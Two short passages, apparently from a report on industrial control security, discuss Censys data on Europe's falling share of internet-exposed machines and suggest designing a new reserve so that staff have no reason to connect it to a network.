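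Data from Europe weakly suggest that regulation reduces the number of exposed machines. Europe's share of the exposed machines that Censys found fell from 36.5 per cent in 2024 to 32 per cent in early 2026, which implies a drop from about 47,000 machines to 43,000 in Europe and a rise of about 11 per cent elsewhere. Censys mentions new European cybersecurity rules as a possible factor but says its data cannot show the cause. France, Italy and Belgium accounted for about 85 per cent of the decline in share. The rules would probably have produced a more even fall across the European Union, so national campaigns or changes at a few phone companies may explain more of the decline.

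The cheapest way to keep a new reserve disconnected is probably to remove the reasons for reconnecting before it opens. Its operators can buy permanent licences, run their own clock, issue their own certificates, hire staff who live nearby, and choose relays and float switches that have no network port. Each of these adds some cost at the start, but staff have little reason to add a link to a site that works normally without one.
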